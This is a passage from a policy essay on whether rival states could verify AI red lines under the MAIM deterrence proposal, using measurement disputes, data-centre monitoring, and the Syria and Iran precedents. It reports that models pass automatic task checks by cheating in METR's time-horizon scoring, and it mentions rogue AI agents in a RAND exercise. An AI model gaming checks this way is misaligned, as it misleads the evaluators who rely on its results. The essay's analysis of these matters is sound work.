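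Moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible would not solve this. Developers improve their models broadly, so a company that only wants a better programming assistant will probably also produce a model that is better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model much more capable by training it further or giving it better software. A foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of the developers' opinions.

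MAIM's proponents answer that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if a government can see whether the line has been crossed, and it can see this only through the inspections that the threat is supposed to produce. He thinks states could break the circle by threatening other assets, which would look more like blackmail. His objection is strong if a state would carry out sabotage only when certain that a rival had crossed the line, but weaker if suspicion would be enough, because the rival would then have a reason to allow inspections.

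How much the gradual approach matters depends on the time between the first visible sign of a recursion and its result. If Hendrycks is right that a recursion would last months, a rival could be unsure when the crossing happened and still act in time. Abecassis notes that others expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Warning time was also a question with Iran, but analysts could base their calculations on the amount of uranium Iran had, and nobody has found an equivalent measure for AI research.

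Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can observe both far more easily than research. He accepts that such a line would delay some of the benefits of AI, because it would prevent advanced development altogether. It would also come late for the United States and China, which already have large data centres. A threat would have to make them give something up, which is usually harder than persuading a state not to start.

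### What governments have declared

As of the beginning of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project for reaching a particular capability, amount of computing or degree of automation. A government may have made such a threat privately, much as Ronald Reagan warned General Zia about uranium in a letter. American limits on chip exports are different because they apply whether or not China crosses a particular line.

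Iran has come closest to making such a threat. On 3 April 2026 its Revolutionary Guards released a video that threatened regional technology sites with "complete and utter annihilation" and singled out Stargate UAE, a vast data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its backers. The threat was conditional on an American attack on Iranian power plants or other critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a similar threat against American-linked data centres in late November, conditional on new American strikes on Iran. In both cases the data centres are valuable targets in a dispute about something else, and nobody would need to measure an AI model to know whether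 the condition had been met.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". President Donald Trump prefers the new term for the technology as a whole. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but China's own text did not adopt it.

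A difference in vocabulary is harmless in a dialogue but could cause trouble in a threat. In the MAIM proposal, "superintelligence" means something nobody has built, whereas American officials now apply nearly the same word to systems already on sale. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A warning against building "superintelligence" would therefore start with a dispute over which systems the word covers.

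Before that summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". At Shenzhen, the leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". Bessent later told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi's broader remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both versions.

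The understanding on military AI sets a limit without a threat, so it is not a red line in the sense used here. It would also be hard to enforce. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

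The incident channel deals with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. A working channel could help settle an attribution dispute, for instance if a runaway American system shut down a Chinese hospital and Beijing suspected a deliberate attack. Beijing would not learn from the channel how close an American laboratory was to automating its research.

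So a government that wanted to declare a red line on AI would have to write the terms itself, and then find out whether a rival had crossed it. It might try to measure how capable a model is, how much research AI has taken over, and how much computing went into training.

### One model with several scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A government might want to base a red line on this measure because it is a single number in an everyday unit.

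In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A model cheats when it passes a task's automatic check without doing the work the task was meant to require. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success because the model met the stated conditions, or exclude it. Scoring cheating more leniently gives a longer time horizon.

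Suppose a government had set its red line at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol well short of the line, and the other two would put it well past. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress. American estimates of Iran's breakout time never differed this much at any one time.

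Most of this is a dispute about measurement, and a larger set of long tasks may narrow part of it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But more tasks would not settle whether a task passed by cheating counts as completed, which is a question of definition. A rival worried about an AI that finds unexpected ways around obstacles might even consider the highest figure the most relevant.

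The disagreement over OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, was of another kind. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The scores were 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its chosen actions. The lower score, which the foundation uses for comparisons, came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it had already seen.

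This is a dispute about classification, since nobody disputes either score. If a red line barred any model from scoring above 90 per cent, whoever drew it would have to say whether "model" included the surrounding software. A company that wanted to stay behind the line would cite its score with the standard harness, and one that wanted to impress investors would cite the score with its own. The two scores also support Abecassis's point that developers can make a model much more capable after training it. A foreign government that had stolen an early copy of Astra and tested it with a plain harness would have badly underestimated it.

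Foreign governments would usually know less than this. They can test a product once a company sells it, but a red line at recursion would concern models that a laboratory uses internally, perhaps months before selling them. Outsiders have no test scores from those models to interpret.

### A quarter of the research and no doubling of pace

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. It has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

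A rival could quote the first figure as proof of a rapid approach to recursion, and Anthropic could quote the second as proof that nothing dramatic had happened. Both may be accurate, as a simple model shows. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times faster than people do, people do the rest at their usual speed, and nobody can start one piece of work before finishing the last. Then

overall speed = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

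The table takes k to be 100, the speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine for an AI researcher.

| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 26 per cent | 1.3 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 75 per cent | 3.9 times |
| 90 per cent | 9.2 times |
| 99 per cent | 50 times |
| 100 per cent | 100 times |

At 26 per cent, even such a fast AI would raise the overall pace by only about a third, so the lack of a doubling is no evidence against Anthropic's figure. The model also supports Abecassis's claim about recursion, that the share can rise smoothly without passing any natural threshold. But most of the acceleration comes at the end, because the last few human tasks hold everything else up. This gives Hendrycks some reason to draw his line at full autonomy, where the danger is concentrated. A rival who judged by the pace of new products would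 notice little until the share was very high, and might then have little time left to respond.

Real research would not follow the table closely. Even a fast AI researcher needs chips and time for experiments, so the final acceleration would probably be smaller than the table shows. An AI can also "lead" a piece of work that still involves people, and Anthropic's 26 per cent may not correspond to a share of working time.

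The two figures differ mainly because of a dispute over how to measure a company's progress from no automation to full automation. A second dispute is over whether supervised work in which the AI "leads" counts towards autonomous research at all. An outsider would also have to decide how far to believe a company's own models when they rate their own contribution. A laboratory that feared sabotage could report a lower share by changing the rating method, without changing how it worked.

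### What did DeepSeek spend?

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks more like uranium because it is a physical quantity that depends on how many chips ran and for how long. But the argument over the Chinese company DeepSeek shows that much can still be disputed even when a developer is unusually open.

In December 2024 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market, and those numbers imply a run of about 57 days. The low cost startled investors in January 2025, and many took it to mean that American companies were overspending enormously.

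DeepSeek had said in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. The two numbers are compatible, because the first covers the rent for a single successful run and the second covers the hardware the company built up over time. But V3 would have been far below a $100 million red line by the first number and far above it by the second. Much of the argument was a classification dispute about what to count, as it was when American officials used different timelines for an Iranian bomb.

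Outsiders could at least check whether the reported computing was plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the weights described above) that are active for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

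6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of what the chips could in theory have done in the reported time, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model. But the amount of text and the hours of chip time are the company's own unverified figures, so the check can show only that its claims are consistent with each other.

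Governments and companies also argued about which chips DeepSeek had. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100 chips, which the United States had barred from sale to China. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute was over whether the banned purchases had happened, and neither side published enough evidence to settle it.

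Outsiders have no comparable figures for the leading closed models of 2026. The developers keep the weights private and do not publish the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the hours of chip time, and there are no well-founded public estimates of training compute. Even with full records, analysts could disagree about how much work to count as training, because developers now do much of it after the initial training, by having the model practise on problems and by using older models to write material for newer ones.

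### What a rival can see from outside

A rival without inside information could still learn a good deal about the buildings. A large data centre takes months or years to build and needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, combine such pictures with building permits to estimate how much power a site can use. Military satellites presumably take better pictures. Stargate UAE did not appear on Google Maps, but the Revolutionary Guards' video zoomed in on the site to show that it was not secret.

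It is harder for an analyst to tell what a data centre is used for than to find the building. Stargate UAE may eventually draw up to a gigawatt, according to IBTimes UK. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needed about 1.5 kilowatts, a gigawatt would supply some 650,000 chips. If these were similar to Nvidia's H100, ran at a typical rate and were all devoted to one training run for 100 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, several hundred times as many as were used to train DeepSeek's V3. If the owner used only 5 per cent of the chips for training and the rest to answer customers' questions, the run would be one-twentieth the size. The building would look the same in both cases and might use about the same amount of electricity.

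This leaves a dispute over measurement, in which observers can set a fairly good upper limit but cannot tell how far below it the true figure is. They would also have to know which type of chip was inside, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

Measuring the electricity supply carefully might narrow the range. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described in 2025 how the chips in a large training run tend to work and pause together, so the site's power demand swings up and down. Demand from thousands of separate customers is smoother. But a rival would need access to the local grid to see these swings, and operators already want to smooth them with batteries and software because the swings can damage equipment.

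Such a test would be even less useful for detecting a recursion. Once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can run thousands of copies the same way it runs copies of a chatbot for customers. From outside, a company whose models write software for other firms would look much like one whose models design their successors.

Chip sales help in estimating a country's total computing power. Governments can count the chips they license for export, and investors can read the makers' accounts. Bessent said in November that China was buying few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could get under licence, and was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The more China relies on its own factories, the less American export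 records reveal about its computing power. Sales figures also do not show where a chip goes after delivery or what it is used for.

### Hidden sites and rented chips

In discussing smuggled chips, Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That claim is fair for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts but doubtful for smaller ones. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about three megawatts, which an ordinary factory or office complex might use. A state could put a cluster of that size in an existing building, with no new construction for a satellite to detect.

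It is uncertain whether a dangerous project could be so small. The leading companies evidently believe they need vast sites, since they pay for them, and a secret project confined to a few thousand chips would probably fall behind. But it could start from a model that others had trained at great expense, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. An accusation that such a project existed would lead to an occurrence dispute, and the accused state could not easily clear itself, because inspecting some buildings would not rule out a project in another.

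Large projects may also become harder for rivals to assess. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the United Arab Emirates is replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites after the Iranian threats. The MAIM proposal had argued that burying a giant data centre would be prohibitively slow and expensive, and had advised states to agree not to fortify them. The Emirates had a more immediate reason to fortify than a race for superintelligence. A rival that wanted to know how much computing power went into one project would now have to identify all its sites and work out which of them were operating together.

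A rival might know where a project was based but not whose it was. Chinese organisations have rented advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the practice. A project could use American-made chips in a building owned by a Gulf company and rented through an intermediary, with the researchers working elsewhere. The rival would face a dispute over who was responsible, and sabotaging the building would harm the host country first. Even when a project was at home, a government might deny responsibility for what its rival regarded as a national effort, because private companies do most frontier AI research.

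Spies could in principle answer many of these questions. MAIM's proponents think that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI developers. They may be right. A government that read a laboratory's messages for months could learn far more about automation than it could from satellite images. At al-Kibar, too, photographs taken inside the building resolved questions that American satellite images had left open.

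A photograph of a reactor is easier to interpret than a conversation about research. An engineer might write to a colleague that the model "ran the whole project by itself this week" and mean that it had finished one experiment, or be joking, or be exaggerating in the hope of a promotion. An intelligence agency that intercepted the message would have to decide how much of the company's work the remark covered and whether anyone had checked the result. It could not publish the message without alerting the company that someone was reading its messages.

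## Would doubt about AI measurements lead to inaction or to early attack?

A government that intercepted such a message would have a reason to worry but very little proof. It might wait for better evidence, as Washington did over sarin in the spring of 2013, or decide that waiting was too dangerous and attack without it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") says that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

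### Reasons to hold back

The chemical attacks in Syria that led to missile strikes had killed dozens of people, while most smaller attacks brought no military response. A laboratory would not kill anyone by automating its own research, so a leader who wanted to stop an intelligence recursion would have to act before it had harmed anybody, relying on test scores or intercepted messages that the other side could dispute one by one.

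A state considering an early attack on a rival's AI program would probably face a rival with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. In 1962 American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missiles. An AI system's self-improvement can't be photographed, so a leader might never have evidence that clear.

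A rival may also have doubts that no measurement of a model would settle. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI. They point out that an adversary may be unsure whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. Given such doubts, they think some added reassurance might be enough to avert a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

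### Arnold's case that poor visibility leads to attack

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worries more about haste. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that MAIM depends on the United States and China seeing each other's progress, and that neither can see it well enough. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake it for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. A government that thinks missing such a breakthrough would leave it permanently dominated may prefer to risk attacking by mistake.

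Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

1. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to track, but they may not show how close a rival is. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.
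2. Progress may come in bursts. A laboratory could achieve a breakthrough and use it before a rival had confirmed that anything had happened.
3. Many laboratories do the work, some of them at several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone. He thinks China has the easier task at present, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly.
4. Spying can itself cause a conflict. An agent who can monitor a laboratory can also steal its work, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

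The false reports would make the other problems worse, because modest results would reassure nobody if a laboratory would publish them whether or not it had made a breakthrough.

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to attack. This part of the argument is less convincing. In a nuclear crisis, a first strike might destroy missiles that the enemy would otherwise fire. But wrecking a rival's data centre does not stop the rival from wrecking yours, because its missiles and most of its hackers do not depend on that building. A state that fears sabotage therefore mainly has reason to protect its own data centres. It has a better reason to attack if it fears the rival's superintelligence, and Arnold's four problems do make that fear harder to calm.

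The DeepSeek episode supports only half of his case. It shows that governments can miss an important advance, but no government is publicly known to have sabotaged the company in response. However, few people took R1, a good model at a low price, for a sign of imminent superintelligence.

### RAND's doubts about a moment of danger

RAND, an American research organisation, has published several studies of this problem. In one from 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the MAIM proposal. Their main worry, as quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, was that it would be very hard to know when the "critical moment of danger" had arrived. They warned that each side would examine the other's research with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI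 terror".

Yet Mazarr also gives reasons to expect restraint. He believes superintelligence would emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single advance would let one state dominate the rest. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. He also thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

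If Mazarr is right about all this, it is not obvious why anyone would be quick to attack. The two claims are consistent only if leaders misjudge the situation, and he accepts that they might. A leader who expected a sudden and decisive advance could be tempted to attack even if progress was actually gradual.

RAND's exercises suggest that people reach very different conclusions from the same situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first country to develop AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive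 response. The exercises had no real stakes, but real advisers would face the same disagreement over definitions.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of conditions that make preventive war more likely and applies it to three scenarios. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four main variables in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, Clark, 2025). They are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

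An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good. They would also have to believe they could attack without starting a general war. If AI spread slowly through armies and economies, a country that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms because many conditions would have to hold at once.

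They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would already know what the technology could do. Its leaders might still dispute how close the rival was, but they would no longer dispute whether the danger was real. They might also expect their AI to help them withstand retaliation.

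Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reaches a much higher figure for a different event. Assuming the United States is ahead, he estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these three personal judgements gives about 25 per cent, but the first two alone imply a 42 per cent chance of serious interference. Delaney counts cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage as well as missiles, so his estimate does not contradict a low probability of war.

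Delaney notes that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Those norms may be weakening, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran did so during a war with the United States, and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

### High stakes against feared retaliation

The threshold formula for acting on uncertain evidence, p > (F + K) / (F + B), can predict either inaction or early attack, depending on the values used. Suppose stopping a real recursion has a benefit B of 100 and attacking a harmless project causes an added harm F of 50. If the cost of attacking, K, is 20, a leader should attack when the probability of a recursion is above about 0.47. If K is 100, the threshold is 1, so the leader should never attack.

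K can easily reach the second value when the target is a nuclear power. If a leader values the damage from a nuclear war at 1,000 and thinks an attack has a one in ten chance of causing one, K is at least 100. A leader who sees a rival's superintelligence as the end of national independence might also set B much higher.

| Benefit of stopping a real recursion (B) | Threshold if the attack costs 20 | Threshold if the attack costs 100 |
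|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | No probability is enough |
| 100 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If B is 1,000, a 15 per cent suspicion would justify a leader in attacking despite the risk of nuclear war, which is the logic behind Arnold's fear. If B is 100, the same leader would do nothing, however good the evidence.

People disagree widely about the size of B. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. If so, the rival would keep its strongest protection and B would be smaller. Patell and Guest's doubts would also lower B. If an adversary thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, and a 60 per cent chance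 that the winner would use it to threaten others' survival, a B of 100 falls to 36. At a cost of 20, the threshold then rises from 0.47 to 0.81.

A game-theoretic model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also supports the case for restraint. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the gain a leader would need to strike first. In the model, the risk of catastrophe does not deter players from racing to deploy AGI in the same way, because waiting does not reduce that risk. Fear of disaster might therefore stop states from attacking each other's projects without slowing the projects down.

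Poor measurement also affects when a leader attacks. With B at 100, F at 50 and K at 20, a leader who thinks a recursion is 60 per cent likely gains 20 on average by attacking now. If another month would settle the question, waiting would be better unless the chance of losing the opportunity was above 58 per cent. But if another month would only move the estimate to 55 or 65 per cent, the leader would attack either way, so waiting gains nothing and any chance of losing the opportunity favours attacking now. A leader who starts at 30 per cent and expects equally little new information will keep holding back. Leaders with bad evidence therefore tend to keep the beliefs they started with, so those who are already afraid may attack early and sceptics may never act.

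### Can an imprecise line still deter?

Dan Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states towards early or mistaken attacks, but say that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They argue that their proposals for inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, though it does not show that governments could see well enough for MAIM to work.

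Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

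The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, even if governments argued about whether it was bad enough to cross the line or who had caused it. The line against recursion is vague and also concerns something hidden.

Vague red lines may have discouraged the most blatant step in some earlier cases, but they did little to stop the steps before it. Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent but apparently stopped short of 90. Pakistan continued to build a bomb while Washington certified that Pakistan did not "possess" one. In Syria, Obama's warning about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons left room for small attacks and did not prevent a very large one at Ghouta.

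That could still be useful with AI, because most of the acceleration from automated research would come when the last human tasks disappeared. A state that really stopped at 90 per cent automation would avoid much of the danger. However, it might be able to automate the rest very quickly, much as a state with uranium enriched to 60 per cent can quickly reach weapons grade.

Hendrycks and Khoja's third answer is that early sabotage can communicate a limit when verbal warnings have failed. The record on this is also mixed. Sarin attacks in Syria apparently stopped after the American strike of 2017 but chlorine attacks did not, so if Assad took the strike as a message, he seems to have thought it covered only sarin. Iran responded to the Natanz explosion of 2021 by enriching uranium to a higher level, so sabotage can also anger a government or convince it to hurry.

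They add that a rival that ignores warnings and fortifies its data centres would confirm its hostile intentions. But the United Arab Emirates is dispersing its planned data centre to protect it from Iranian missiles. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. A government might follow this advice to prevent a war, and its rival might still think it was preparing to win the race.

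Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a series of games. Adding dangers that threaten both sides to the model, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that rivals would eventually accept inspections, but a model cannot show that real governments would see those dangers the same way.

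### Sabotage without public proof

A government that uses hackers or insiders does not have to convince voters, allies or a legislature first. David Cameron lost a vote on Syria in which MPs demanded better evidence, but nobody would hold such a vote on tampering with a Chinese company's training data. A few officials could decide using intelligence they never had to publish.

Secrecy can also reduce the harm that comes from acting. Suppose covert sabotage leads to a harm of 5 if nobody traces it and 100 if the victim does, and the chance of being traced is one in ten. The average harm is then 14.5. Corrupting a model that turns out to be harmless might add only 10, but sabotage might merely delay a dangerous project, with a benefit of 40 instead of 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the probability that the project is dangerous is above 0.49. A leader who would never order a missile strike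 with a harm of 100 might order sabotage at about even odds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why doubt may do more to prevent open attacks than hidden ones.

Fewer people would also be able to catch a mistake. Outsiders could examine the American case on Ghouta and find the weakness in its map of launch sites. If a government secretly damaged a harmless AI project, its own agencies might be the only ones who could discover the error, and they would have little reason to announce it. The victim might blame a software fault. A country that suffered an ordinary fault might also mistake it for sabotage and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

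In another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Real officials might have to decide whether such agents had escaped by accident or a government had sent them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was behind it. That is plausible, since a company that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that sabotage can send a message. If engineers never discover why a model performs badly, they cannot know that they crossed a line. The saboteur would have to warn them privately, giving up some of the secrecy that made the attack low-risk.

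Inaction would be just as hard to see. When Obama did not bomb Syria in 2013, the public knew, and historians can now compare his reasons with the evidence he had. If a president considered sabotaging a laboratory and decided against it, the public might not learn of it for decades. The president would not have to cite weak evidence, either as the real reason or as an excuse. Outsiders who saw no response could not tell whether the government had doubted that the line was crossed, feared retaliation or already planted a flaw in the model.

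### Where the comparison with Syria and Iran fails

The Syrian and Iranian cases are more useful for understanding how governments argue about evidence than for predicting whether a government would attack an AI project.

| | Syria | Iran | A rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before a response | Deaths from chemical weapons | None from enrichment itself | Probably none |
| Agreed unit of measurement | None for the size of an attack | Kilograms of uranium at each level of enrichment | None |
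| Outside inspectors | Often blocked or delayed | At declared sites until June 2025 | None |
| Risk of retaliation | Syria, perhaps with Russian help | Iran, much weakened by June 2025 | A nuclear-armed state |
| Time to decide | Weeks or months | Days or weeks in the later estimates | Disputed, from days to years |

The AI case resembles Syria mainly in the disputes over wording and access. A state could automate its research in small steps, just as Syria used small amounts of gas, and could keep outsiders away from the best evidence. But investigators in Syria were studying attacks that had already happened, and had bodies, craters and witnesses to work with. An AI red line is meant to be preventive, so evidence that good might come too late.

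Iran is a closer comparison, because other governments also had to judge a programme before it produced a weapon. A government that wanted to attack an AI project could argue as Marco Rubio did about Iran's means of building a bomb, and treat a large data centre and a capable model as enough reason to attack without proving a recursion. Disputed measurements would then not prevent an attack.

However, Israel had badly weakened Iran and its allies before the American strikes, and nothing comparable has happened to the United States or China. Both countries are also developing advanced AI, so either could face the accusation it made against the other.

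Two governments could agree exactly on how far a laboratory had automated its research and still disagree about whether that justified a war, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. Everyone who argued about Iran's uranium, by contrast, knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

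## Which rules leave less room for dispute?

Rules can settle who decides whether a state has crossed a line, and how much evidence that decision needs, before anyone has a stake in a particular answer. Governments would still have to judge how dangerous a superintelligence would be, because rules cannot determine that.

### Leave the finding to a standing body

Letting somebody else judge the evidence is one way to keep a reluctant government from finding it too weak. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, the panel that named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

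The Council gave the panel a one-year mandate and renewed it once, in November 2016. On 24 October 2017, two days before the panel reported that Syria was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a second renewal, saying it wanted to read the report before deciding. After reading it, Russia vetoed an American draft on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese draft that would have extended the mandate by only 30 days. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples that other people had collected. Both complaints were true, but neither justified ending the panel.

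After the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new panel. Britain and its allies then took the question to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto. On 27 June they voted 82 to 24, well above the required two-thirds, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019. The team investigates Syrian cases where fact-finders have established that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and on which the earlier panel did not report. It names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were responsible, but it cannot impose penalties.

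The change of forum solved the problem of the veto, but the findings came very late.

| Attack | Who made the finding | Date of the finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | August 2016 | 28 months |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | October 2017 | Under 7 months |
| Latamneh, March 2017 | OPCW team | April 2020 | 3 years |
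| Saraqeb, February 2018 | OPCW team | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW team | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

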